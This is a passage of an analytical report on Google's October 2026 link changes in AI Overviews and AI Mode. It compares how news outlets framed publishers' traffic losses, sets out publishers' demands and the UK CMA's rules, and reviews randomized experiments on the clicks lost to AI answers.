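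In *Only the facts*, Diaz (2026) gave fact-checking the AI answer as another reason for Android Central readers to click. Google's stated aim, quoted by Abu-Fadel, was to make exploring the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging". Fact-checking is a narrower purpose, and it implies that the answer might be wrong. It is also a rather weak reason for publishers to expect visits, because people who trust an answer won't check it.

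Gangwar and Li, like the search reporters, published in the same minute as Google's post. They may have opened with Google's view of the changes because they had its material in advance. Gangwar turned to publishers in the last sentence, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the links can offset the "substantial loss of traffic" that many have had since AI Overviews launched. The article gives no figure for that loss.

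A few hours later, Google Discovery, a Brazilian site about Google, published *Google reformula buscas com IA para tentar levar mais cliques aos sites* (Fraga, 2026), which emphasized websites. Its headline means that Google was reworking AI search "to try to bring more clicks to sites", though its summary called the effect on traffic from unpaid search results still uncertain. Fraga had good grounds for describing Google's purpose this way, since Schwartz noted that Google always presents such changes as encouraging clicks. But this purpose doesn't show what caused the changes, because Google could want websites to get more clicks whether or not their traffic had fallen.

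### One agency story under several headlines

Most of the articles that put publishers' losses near the top seem to go back at least partly to Agence France-Presse (AFP). AFP is a news agency, and other outlets reprint its stories, often under their own headlines. Four outlets credited AFP for their whole article:

- Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026), from Pakistan
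- Deccan Chronicle's *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026), from India
- Folha de S.Paulo's *Google aumentará visibilidade de notícias e links em seu Modo IA* (2026), from Brazil
- La Nación's *Google reforma las búsquedas con IA para favorecer a medios* (2026), from Paraguay

Three reports from the following days have a more complicated origin: Internetua's *Google змінить пошукову видачу з ШІ після скарг видавців* (2026) from Ukraine, Al Bayan's *نزيف زيارات المواقع الإخبارية يدفع جوجل للتحرك والبحث عن حلول* (2026) from the United Arab Emirates, and 24matins' *Google retouche sa recherche par IA pour remettre les liens en vue* (2026) from France.

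| Outlet | Headline in English | How the headline connects the losses with Google's move | How the text connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo News | Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results | No connection | "as publishers warn" |
| Deccan Chronicle | Google boosts news and link visibility in AI Mode | No connection | "as brands and news publishers warn" |
| Folha de S.Paulo | Google will increase visibility of news and links in its AI Mode | No connection | "amid complaints" |
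| La Nación | Google reforms AI searches to favor media after traffic loss | "after", plus a purpose | "while" media warn |
| Internetua | Google will change AI search results after publishers' complaints about falling traffic | "after" complaints | "against the background of" criticism |
| Al Bayan | Bleeding of news sites' visits pushes Google to act and look for solutions | "pushes" | "at a time when" visits are falling |
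| 24matins | Google touches up its AI search to put links back in view | No connection | "in this context" |

In every row, the article's opening is worded more cautiously than the strongest headlines. Words such as "as", "while" and "amid" indicate only that two things were happening at the same time. "After" indicates which came first, and many readers will infer that the first caused the second.

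La Nación's headline goes further by also giving Google a purpose, "to favor media". The AFP text underneath supports neither the purpose nor the cause. The purpose also doesn't fit the announcement very well. The carousels mainly help news sites, but the block of official links would help an airline or a government office, and the inline links go to websites of all kinds.

The two English versions share most of their text but open differently. Deccan Chronicle began by reporting that brands and publishers were warning of a sharp decline in their traffic. Geo News began with their explanation for the decline, that AI summaries "are diverting users away" from their websites.

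Geo News and La Nación both report that news publishers' traffic from Google fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat, which measures news sites' audiences. Folha de S.Paulo printed a shorter version of the AFP story without that figure. All three versions mention unnamed studies showing that AI summaries make people open links less often. Those studies are about AI answers in general, and AFP does not assess whether moving the links or adding pictures would change the result.

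AFP also made a small error in reporting that Google was expanding the carousels "worldwide". Google had announced an expansion to more countries and languages without listing them. Folha de S.Paulo added a misleading subheading, which said that a ranking change would put readers' favorite sites above others. The story itself says only that Google would prioritize chosen sites within the carousel, and other accounts of the announcement say only that Google would highlight them.

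### Where the later reports came from

24matins repeats the "worldwide" error without crediting AFP. Two reporters are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the error helps trace where a report came from. 24matins also repeats the statement by Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. That figure dates from Alphabet's results for the second quarter of 2025, and Google had since published a higher one, which a reporter researching the story independently in October 2026 would probably have found.

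The French article has details that AFP's English version lacks. For example, it says Google will show posts from social networks and forums when someone is looking for opinions. Its writer, Morgan Fromentin, may have used a longer French version of the AFP story, Google's post, or both.

The French article adds its own framing with the subheading "Le trafic s'érode, Google corrige le tir", roughly "Traffic is eroding, Google adjusts its aim", which implies that Google had accepted that its earlier design was off target. The article later also attributes the timing to the large number of people AI Overviews and AI Mode now reach. Fromentin quotes nobody at Google for either explanation.

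The 40% figure is also less relevant to French readers, because people using AI Overviews and AI Mode in France can have caused almost none of the fall. According to 24matins, the features arrived there only at the end of July, the month in which Chartbeat's comparison ends.

Internetua reprinted its article from another Ukrainian site, kurs.com.ua. The article cites Google's post, The Verge and Folha de S.Paulo. Folha had printed AFP's story, so part of the Ukrainian account is AFP copy that came through the Brazilian paper. The headline's wording may have come from Folha too. Publishers "warn" in AFP's English and Spanish versions, but Folha used the word "complaints", as did the Ukrainian headline. The word could also have come from The Verge or a Ukrainian editor.

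The Ukrainian article discusses the likely effect of the changes more thoroughly than any other in the sample. It notes that Google did not forecast how many extra visits the links would bring, that some features were still tests, and that Google was changing where links appear rather than giving up AI answers. It leaves open whether the changes can make up for the lost visits that publishers attribute to AI search.

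The article also cites the Pew Research Center's finding that people in the United States clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of cases, and warns that this does not describe current traffic. The warning is justified because Pew collected its data in March 2025, before seven of the nine earlier rounds of link changes. The 1% figure therefore refers mostly to designs that Google has since replaced.

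The last article in the sample, *Google aumentará la visualización de noticias en el modo IA* (Gómez Goyeneche, 2026), appeared in the Colombian business newspaper La República on 24 October. In the full headline, Google shows more news "while" media audiences fall. The word "while" leaves the cause open, but "audiences" is too broad if it refers to visits from Google. A newspaper can lose search visits and keep much of its audience through its app, its newsletters or people who type in its address. Al Bayan reported from Chartbeat's data that total traffic across the company's network had stayed fairly steady while visits from search fell or leveled off.

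These seven articles may contain only two or three independent pieces of reporting, so counting them as separate confirmations would be a mistake. Four reprint AFP, the French one probably draws on it, the Ukrainian one draws on a reprint, and Al Bayan credits AFP for part of its text. All seven also depend on Google for what it announced.

### Al Bayan's headline

On 18 October, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published the headline with the strongest causal claim. Its subject is the "bleeding" of visits to news sites, and its verb is "yadfa'", which means "pushes" or "drives". In the subheading, the newspaper reported that search referrals had fallen by 40%. The sample includes no other Arabic outlet, so this headline does not show how the Arabic press as a whole framed the changes.

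Al Bayan bylined its story "agencies" and credited AFP for one paragraph. In that paragraph, Google's move "comes after" studies showed that ready-made answers reduce people's need to open the original sites. AFP's English story also mentions such studies, but in a separate sentence, without connecting them to Google's decision. Either AFP's Arabic service or an editor at Al Bayan made that connection.

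The rest of the article can't have come from the short AFP story alone. It gives Chartbeat's figure as 40.2%, adds a separate figure for Google Discover (a feed of suggested articles), and cites Pew and the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. It also correctly describes the carousels as reaching more countries and languages, which suggests the writer had Google's announcement or a more exact account of it. Newsrooms commonly use the label "Agencies" for articles compiled from several services, and here it probably also covers some of the newspaper's own research.

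Al Bayan was unusually careful about why traffic fell. It wrote that Pew's findings are not enough to prove that AI caused the whole decline, and it described other changes, including people's move to social and video platforms for news and a long decline in interest in news.

The article weighs the claim that AI answers reduced visits to news sites and finds it only partly proved. By contrast, its headline claims that lost visits made Google act, although the opening paragraph says only that the two came at the same time. The headline's last words, "look for solutions", also suggest that Google accepts publishers' losses as a problem it has to solve.

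La Nación had used a similar framing two days earlier and Internetua the day before, so it is not specific to Arabic-language outlets. The framing also varied within a single language. In Spanish, La Nación wrote "after", while the Colombian headline used "while". The AFP reprints suggest that much depends on who writes the headline, because the same story ran with a causal headline in Paraguay and neutral ones in Brazil, India and Pakistan.

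News outlets also have a stake in this story because they want the clicks too. Android Authority, Jetstream, Geo News, Deccan Chronicle and 24matins all invite readers, on the same page as their articles, to choose them as a Preferred Source. 24matins, a French site, promises that its articles will then appear higher in the reader's news. This doesn't make their reporting wrong, but a headline about publishers' troubles forcing Google to act describes what publishers would like to be true.

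### Did lost traffic push Google to act?

Google's stated reasons for its link changes mostly concern people who search. In October, Budaraju promised clearer links and context about sources, and the May post was also about helping searchers. In December 2025, Stein and Zaidi described features "designed to help users and websites", but they explained those features by what people now want from search, such as faster information and sources they trust, rather than by lost visits.

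Google had also disputed that websites were losing clicks overall. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Google could hardly then give publishers' losses as its reason for the changes without contradicting itself, so the other reasons it gave are only weak evidence about its motives.

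Reid's statement does not refute the 40% figure either. She made it in August 2025, at the start of the period Chartbeat measured, and she was describing all websites together, so news sites could have lost visits while shops and forums gained them.

In the same post, Reid wrote that Google had "recently heard some questions" about what AI meant for traffic to websites, so the company knew about the complaints. By October 2026, Reid, the head of Search, had been answering such questions in public for more than a year. They probably had some influence on how her teams designed links.

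More recently, Reid has given a motive unrelated to publishers. In an interview reported in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026), she said that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". If that is what Google sees in its data, it has a commercial reason to show links even if no publisher complains. But the interview appeared more than a month after the October announcement, and it is more comfortable for an executive to cite user demand than pressure from critics.

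The timing gives the causal claim only limited support. Google began advertising better links in AI Overviews in August 2024, almost a year before the period in which Chartbeat measured the 40% fall, so the fall can't have started the series of updates. It could have sped them up after December 2025, though the arrival of AI Mode also accounts for some of the faster pace.

Reporters had also been citing publishers' discontent as background to Google's announcements for months. eWeek's *Google Unveils 5 New AI Search Features* reported the May changes alongside criticism from publishers and users who feared a loss of traffic. In June, Hutchinson's *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (2026) presented another step by Google as an attempt to reassure publishers. Because this discontent was already the background to earlier announcements, it can't explain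 why Google made this one in October.

In August, Apig, which represents French daily newspapers, took its complaint about AI summaries to France's competition authority. Geo News and 24matins both mention this complaint, which was the nearest specific event before the announcement. Google had already launched the carousels and the Preferred Sources setting by then. The complaint might have encouraged Google to extend them or to announce the extension sooner, but it might equally have had no effect.

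Google's other decisions make it harder to believe that its main aim was to restore publishers' traffic. Only about seven weeks before the October changes, it had begun opening some AI Overviews at full length, and one of the October tests links publishers' names to another Google page. Google also released no click figures to show that the links were helping.

These decisions are weaker evidence against the idea that Google was responding to complaints, because a company can answer its critics with more visible links whether or not clicks increase. Losses produce complaints, but the two are different causes, so Internetua's headline was more defensible than Al Bayan's. Still, everything Google did is also consistent with the ordinary product development Li described.

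Reporters could safely write that Google made the changes while publishers were losing search visits and complaining about it. They could also reasonably infer that the complaints had some influence. Using the word "pushes" would require evidence from inside Google, such as messages in which managers discuss why they wanted the new links. A lawsuit like Penske Media's is probably the most likely way for such messages to become public.

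## What publishers said and what they were asking for

The publishers whose losses made those headlines seem to have said very little about the new links. A web search found no statement on the October changes from a publisher, publishing executive or trade body, though some may exist, for example in subscriber-only trade titles. The warnings in AFP's story are about AI summaries in general, not the new links.

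The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents US news and magazine publishers, asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice on 7 October to investigate Google's spam policies. Google announced the link changes eight days later.

On 26 October, seven trade bodies from Europe and Canada asked the European Union and the Canadian government for a "firm commitment" to support independent media. Rijo (2026) reports in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* that they called AI summaries in search engines the most immediate challenge. They want to decide who uses their work, see how others use it, and get paid. They did not name Google or any other technology company.

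Three days later, five French groups announced a complaint to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode. Their members include magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites and digital marketing firms. The groups raised concerns about visibility, traffic, business models and the lack of effective control over their content, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They did not publish the complaint or any traffic figures.

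The French complaint came two weeks after the October changes, but the groups had probably started work on it before they knew about the new links. They based it on evidence they had gathered since 22 July, when Google launched both features in France. The links evidently didn't persuade them to drop it, although two weeks was hardly long enough to measure any effect.

Publishers may also have stopped expecting much from such announcements. An earlier Digiday article, *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, described publishers as used to Google's "placating promises of more traffic and better-quality clicks".

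### Five demands

Publishers had five main demands in 2026, and the October changes could help with two of them.

| Demand | Could the October changes meet it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More visits from AI answers | Partly, if people click the new links | Publishers could start to check with Google's new click data |
| Clearer credit for sources | Partly | A legal duty for Google in the UK |
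| Click data | No | Google added clicks on 1 December |
| Control over use in AI answers | No | An opt-out for whole sites; controls for single pages due in the UK by March 2027 |
| Payment | No | Deals with some publishers; complaints in France and the EU |

The most detailed record of these demands is *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It sets out what publishers and others asked for, how Google replied and what the regulator decided. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for how Google behaves. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026, invited responses, and imposed the final version on 3 June.

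The October changes come closest to meeting the demand for clearer credit. In January, the CMA proposed that Google give "sufficient" attribution to the pages it uses. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian Media Group and others wanted something stronger, such as "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google replied that it already had good reason to credit sources, and that a rule could reduce clicks to publishers. It was especially worried about having to credit every page that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, which it said could mean showing dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources.

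The CMA dropped the phrase "significant contribution" and did not prescribe a design. Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. It may balance this against user experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources.

Higher inline links and thumbnails fit this duty well, so Google may have had a legal reason for the changes, although it had been making similar ones since long before the rule existed. The rule also requires Google to explain publicly how it credits sources. Google's November account of how it selects links covers the same subject and mentions a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so Google probably wrote it at least partly for the CMA.

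### What publishers wanted to know about clicks

In January, the CMA proposed that Google give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rate for its AI features, separately from those for ordinary search. The regulator kept that level of detail in June. In October, Google told Schwartz that it was still working out which metrics would help site owners most, although the CMA had already told it that clicks were one of them.

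Google released the click data about three months before the CMA's deadline. According to the CMA, Google had nine months to make all the required changes, which gave it until early March 2027. The British rule is a more likely reason for the release than complaints in the trade press, but Google could have been responding to both.

Publishers also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, the most common request about data. The CMA cites 16 responses with this request, including those from the BBC, DMG Media (which owns the *Daily Mail*) and the travel companies Skyscanner and Trainline. Some respondents argued that people use the two features differently and that each sends a different amount of traffic to websites. Google answered that the features increasingly work as one, since users move between them mid-search, and that separate figures would fluctuate too much to be useful.

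The CMA did not require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. These would make the October changes easier to judge, because some of the changes reached only one feature or reached the two at different times. For example, if the redesigned "Dive Deeper" links brought more clicks in AI Mode in late November, a fall in clicks from AI Overviews could hide the gain in a combined figure.

Publishers also asked to know how often and why Google crawls their pages, and which kinds of queries lead it to use their content in AI answers. The CMA did not add these items to the requirement either.

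It did add a requirement that may prove more useful than any of them. Google must label the visits it sends, so that publishers can see whether each one came from an AI feature or from the rest of search. This would make the effect of new links much easier to find in a site's own analytics. Publishers could also test Google's old claim that clicks from AI Overviews are of "higher quality" by using their own records to compare how long the two groups of visitors stay and how many of them subscribe.

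The consultation responses show what organized publishers were asking for, but they are not a survey. Respondents chose to take part, many were large companies or trade bodies, and they were commenting on rules the CMA had already drafted. The decision cites only two responses, from DMG Media and the consumer group Which?, for the view that the CMA should speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. Other publishers may also want payment, but the consultation was mainly about control, data and credit.

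Opinions also can't show how many visits publishers lose to AI answers, or whether new links bring any back. A publisher would want click data whether its traffic was rising or falling.

### The opt-out control

Publishers demanded control because they faced an all-or-nothing choice. In an undated statement, the News/Media Alliance complained that publishers had to either let Google use their content for AI or disappear from its search results. Shortly after the CMA published its proposals in January 2026, Google said it would explore an opt-out. The News/Media Alliance said it was "cautiously optimistic", but its chief executive, Danielle Coffey, added that Google was acting only under pressure from regulators.

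In February, Google's Sulina Connal called an opt-out from AI Overviews a "huge engineering project", according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google began testing an opt-out with some British site owners in June, so either the project was smaller than her description suggested or it was already well under way in February.

The control is a switch in Search Console. A site that uses it stays in ordinary search but no longer appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI Overviews in Discover, and Google no longer uses its pages to ground answers there. Google confirmed that a site that opts out gets no traffic or impressions from the AI features. It also confirmed that it will not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Google planned to offer the control worldwide after the British test.

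If a publisher opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites and show it above the publisher's ordinary link. For example, a newspaper might get 200 visits a week through links in AI Overviews and 800 through ordinary results on the same pages (invented figures). If it opted out, it would lose the 200. To replace them, it would need 200 more people to scroll past an answer based on its competitors' reporting and click its ordinary link.

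If many publishers opted out together, Google might have too few good sources to write a useful answer. But no single newspaper can cause that, and each has a reason to stay in while others leave. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. This could be why the French groups still complained in October that they had no effective control, though they may have meant that the opt-out switch was not yet available to them.

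The October changes make links in AI answers more valuable, so publishers also lose more by opting out. If better links raised the newspaper's visits from 200 to 300, it would lose 100 more visits by opting out.

News sites that opt out could also lose their place in Top Stories in some searches. NewzDash found in July that Google sometimes shows Top Stories inside an AI Overview, where opted-out sites may get no impressions. Google's June announcement doesn't mention Top Stories. The British rule may not help, because its ban on treating opted-out sites differently covers only results outside the AI features.

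The CMA required more than Google first offered. Publishers wanted to withhold individual pages, so that a newspaper could, for example, keep its investigations out of AI answers but leave its recipes in. Google objected that this would confuse users and require crawling pages repeatedly, which would burden both sides. The CMA found no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling and included that control in the rule. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google had called such a control feasible but said it would need the full nine months.

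The rule also covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on selected material. Many publishers feared that Google would otherwise use their articles for fine-tuning after they had opted out of grounding. Google doesn't have to remove anything a model has already learned, and it can still use articles in open-source datasets even if their publisher has opted out. Publishers objected to the exception for datasets, but the CMA kept it because anyone can use them.

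These rights apply to answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. *Le Monde* could use them to keep its articles out of answers in London but not in Paris. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) separately obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. This may reassure publishers who fear that Google will punish them for opting out.

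In July, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported a warning at a Press Gazette event that publishers should not waste this chance. It also reported that Google's new deals with publishers prevent them from opting out of AI indexing. If so, a publisher that accepts a deal gives up some control and can no longer threaten to leave when the deal comes up for renewal.

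By October, publishers were still debating whether to use the control. Wilson-Beales (2026) headlined a newsletter *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* a week before Google announced the new links.

### Payment and the competition cases

Publishers disagree about how far payment should replace the older arrangement, in which Google uses their pages and sends them readers. Adding links is a way to repair that arrangement. When Google launched AI Mode in 2025, the News/Media Alliance called links "the last redeeming quality of search" and described using content without any return as theft, which implies that enough visits would count as a return. Publishers that have given up on getting those visits back have more reason to ask for money.

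France has the clearest case on payment. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) dates Apig's complaint to the French competition authority to 11 August, 20 days after Google launched its AI features there. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) explains that Apig wants the authority to make Google pay for using newspapers' content in AI Overviews. A month earlier, the same authority had ordered Meta to resume talks with publishers in good faith and to hand over data on payment within 15 days. That order is an encouraging but not decisive precedent for Apig, because it concerned another company and required negotiations rather than a particular price.

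Since 9 December 2025, the European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI under the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant position. The five French groups want to add their evidence to this investigation. Rijo notes that it could lead to binding changes or to fines of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. Publishers would not receive the money from a fine, so binding changes could help them more, but the groups have not said publicly which changes they want.

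In Britain, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), last updated on 4 August, lists duties on control, information, metrics and credit, but none on payment. The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said in January that the regulator would give its first measures 12 months to work before deciding whether publishers needed help to get fair terms. After Google announced further AI changes to search in May, the CMA said it could bring that work forward if necessary.

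The regulator reasons that control will lead to payment, because a publisher that can withhold its articles has something to sell. The Financial Times made a similar argument for page-level controls. But the threat to withhold articles works only if doing so would hurt Google more than the publisher, and it probably wouldn't for a newspaper whose reporting Google can find elsewhere.

American publishers, including Penske Media, have also gone to court. In late October, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarized an article in The Verge and reported that publishers' legal challenges to AI Overviews had stalled.

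### Google's answer

Google has conceded part of the argument about payment. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reported in June that the company was exploring new kinds of AI partnerships. The Financial Times had joined one of Google's AI pilots by February. But Google can choose which publishers to offer partnerships to, whereas Apig wants a regulator to make Google pay.

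Google also disputes that publishers get nothing in return. It told the CMA that separate controls for grounding and training would allow "free-riding", because publishers could keep the traffic from AI answers while refusing to help train the models. The News/Media Alliance replied that it was "obviously ridiculous" for Google to call publishers "free riders". Coffey argued that if Google provided all the value, it would let publishers opt out.

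Her argument was persuasive while Google offered no opt-out. Now that publishers can opt out, how many do so and how Google responds should give a better idea of whether publishers need Google more than it needs them. But a publisher may stay in only because it fears falling behind its competitors.

In the November interview on the FOMO Sapiens show, Liz Reid said that people want both AI and the web, but want some kinds of web content much more than others. Schwartz quotes her as saying that a page that exists only to give the time zone in Japan is "just not that useful" any more. Her other example was fashion advice. Someone who never cared about clothes may be happy to ask a chatbot what to wear, but someone who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still wants to hear from people whose taste they admire. Reid said demand remained strong for personal expertise, unique experiences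 and in-depth research, and was weaker for "very shallow surface level reporting".

This is plausible, and it matches Google's advice to site owners to publish original work. But Reid's examples are easy cases, because the time zone page is cheap to make and easy to replace. News reporting is often expensive to produce but easy to summarize. A newspaper may spend six months finding out that a hospital concealed deaths, and an AI answer can give the finding in one sentence. Many readers will be satisfied with that, though some will want the full investigation.

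If an AI answer depends on a newspaper's report, the report is valuable to Google even when nobody clicks on it. Publishers base their demand for payment on this use. In the passages Schwartz quotes, Reid discusses what readers want but not what Google owes its sources.

She also gave no figures there. If she is right, links in AI answers should bring more visits to reviews, opinion and long investigations than to short news items and reference pages. Publishers can now use the click data in Search Console to compare these types of article, although an article's subject and the position of its link will also affect how many clicks it gets.

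## What experiments show about AI answers and clicks

Two research teams have removed AI answers from some people's Google results and left them in place for others. In both experiments, websites got more clicks when the AI answers were removed. Neither team changed the links inside the answers, so the results help explain publishers' losses but can't show whether the October changes reduced those losses.

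### Why random assignment matters

Many of the figures in this debate come from comparing searches with an AI Overview to searches without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), for example, reports that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. It warns that this comparison cannot establish whether overviews caused the difference.

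Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an overview. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may leave without clicking even when there is no overview, while someone who types the name of their bank will nearly always click. If Google shows overviews mainly on the first kind of search, results pages with overviews will get fewer clicks even if the overviews have no effect.

*Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis by Scrunch, which sells AI search tools, found that about 20% of news searches with an AI Overview led to a visit to a publisher's site, compared with 30% of those without one. Scrunch attributed most of the gap to the kinds of searches Google picks for overviews.

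Randomly assigning who sees overviews removes this problem, because the two groups will make similar searches on average. Researchers can then take only the searches for which Google had prepared an overview and compare the clicks of people who saw it with those of people who did not. Apart from chance, any difference comes from the overview.

### The AI Overviews experiment

On 1 July 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reported on a revised working paper by Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University and Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business. The first version appeared in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* in April (Agarwal and Sen, 2026).

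The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. They excluded 19 people who worked for Google as search quality raters.

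Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension also randomly assigned participants to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people and sent 295 to AI Mode for every search. For the other 374, it deleted any AI Overview before they saw it and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in the unchanged and deleted-Overview groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

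The April draft gives results both for searches that triggered an overview and for those that did not:

| Outcome | Google unchanged | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks to websites per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click to a website, overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click to a website, no overview triggered | 50% | 47% |

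"Clicks to websites" counts unpaid clicks from anywhere on the page, including links inside the overview, so overviews cut clicks by 38% even with the visits from their own links included. In the June revision, the averages were 0.37 with the overview and 0.62 with it removed, a cut of 39.8%. The rows for searches without an overview test the method, because the extension had nothing to delete there. The differences in those rows are small and could be due to chance.

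Among people who saw Google unchanged, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63. This gap, measured without random assignment, is close to the true effect shown in the table, so Google's choice of which searches get an overview explains little of it in this sample. Scrunch's result may differ because it looked only at news.

Google showed overviews on about four in ten searches in the study, so the loss across all searches was smaller. In the April draft, people made 0.64 clicks per search with overviews hidden and 0.52 with Google unchanged, a fall of 19%. A little of that fall comes from searches the extension never altered.

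Overviews almost certainly reduced clicks to websites in this sample, but the true loss could be well above or below 40%. Over two weeks, people who saw overviews made an average of 16 clicks on the searches that triggered them. People with overviews hidden made 7.6 more, with a margin of error of about four clicks.

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen switched the groups. People who began to see overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. This is good evidence that the first result did not come from a hidden difference between the groups, though Sen said in Seufert's podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that only about 60% of participants kept the extension.

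The loss of clicks varied with the overview's position and the type of search. Hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it was at the top of the page, but made no difference when it was lower down. Agarwal and Sen caution that Google chose those positions, so the searches themselves may differ. The loss was also concentrated in searches for information. There was no measurable effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy or do something, but there were far fewer of these searches.

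In one of the October changes, Google is testing a block of official links on tasks such as claiming an airline refund, where only one site can help. If those searches resemble the ones with no measurable loss, there are few lost visits for the block to recover. But a question like "how do I get a refund" might count as a search for information, and then the block could recover more.

The experiment did not include phones, and its paid volunteers may not search like everyone else. It also ended before Google generally released its pop-up links, so it did not test the October changes or five of the nine earlier rounds of link changes.

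### A second experiment, and AI Mode

Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,100 people and published the results in August. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* that removing Google's AI features raised click-through by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's April figures show a similar gain of about ten points, with the share of all searches that led to a click rising from 40% to 50%. Liu (2026) writes in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that both experiments found a cut in clicks of about 40% on searches where an overview appears.

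The two studies agree less about AI Mode. Wang and colleagues found that giving people only AI Mode lowered click-through by 18.8 points, while Agarwal and Sen's figures show a drop of about ten points. Agarwal and Sen call this part of their study exploratory because many people in their AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than most. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which may make clicks per search look higher.

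Wang and colleagues also found that people given only AI Mode were 11.2 points more likely to use competing search engines. Links in AI Mode might therefore help Google keep users as well as placate publishers.

### Were the lost clicks worth anything?

Google's reply to findings like these is its 2024 claim that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are of "higher quality". Liz Reid has since said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", visits that end almost at once. If so, many of the visits publishers lost may have been worth little to them.

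The June revision tests this claim with three measures. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, whether or not people saw overviews. About 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds without any further activity. Time on site did not differ measurably between the groups either. Agarwal and Sen chose at least some of these measures before seeing the data. Their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists time on the clicked page as a main outcome and bounce rate as a secondary one.

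People who weren't shown overviews made the extra clicks that overviews would have prevented. If those clicks were poor, the average visit in that group should look worse. If every extra click had ended within ten seconds and the other visits had lasted as long as usual, about half of the group's visits would have been that short. The actual share was 18%, so Agarwal and Sen's data rule out the idea that overviews remove only worthless visits.

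A weaker version of the claim could still be true. If 22% of the extra visits had been very short, the group's share of very short visits would have risen only to just under 20%, which might be too small a change to detect in a study of this size. But a difference that small would not help publishers much. With 0.37 clicks per search instead of 0.62, each remaining click would have to be worth 68% more to make up for the loss.

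Google may also be measuring something the study did not. Sen suggested in the podcast that visitors might buy more after seeing an overview, which the extension could not record. The study also had too few clicks on links inside overviews to judge their quality separately. Google could have a real result about those clicks, or about particular kinds of site. But the only public test of time spent, the measure Google named in 2024, found no difference, and Google has published no data of its own.

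### A site that opted out

Publishers can run a different experiment by taking their own site out of Google's AI features. Cyrus Shepard, who runs the SEO firm Zyppy, did this with the firm's website for 28 days in September 2026. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) estimated that AI features had been bringing the site about 21% of its Google clicks. Southern (2026) reported the result on 9 November in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*.

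Before the test, the site had 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in AI answers. These fell to zero within an hour of the opt-out. Liu confirmed the drop with outside data. Shortly before the test, Google cited Zyppy in 6 of the 10 overviews Liu could check for searches where the site ranked in the top ten. During the test, it cited Zyppy in none of 7 such overviews.

At the time, Search Console gave only a site's total clicks, so Shepard compared the total when the site was in AI answers with the total when it was not. He treated the difference as mostly clicks from AI answers. This gave an estimated CTR of 0.9% for links in AI answers, with a likely range of 0.7% to 1.1%. The site's overall CTR in Google Search was about 0.4%.

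The 21% follows from these numbers. Out of every 10,000 impressions, about 1,000 were in AI answers. At a click rate of 0.9%, those would bring 9 of the site's 40 clicks. That is 22.5%, and Shepard's unrounded figures presumably give 21%.

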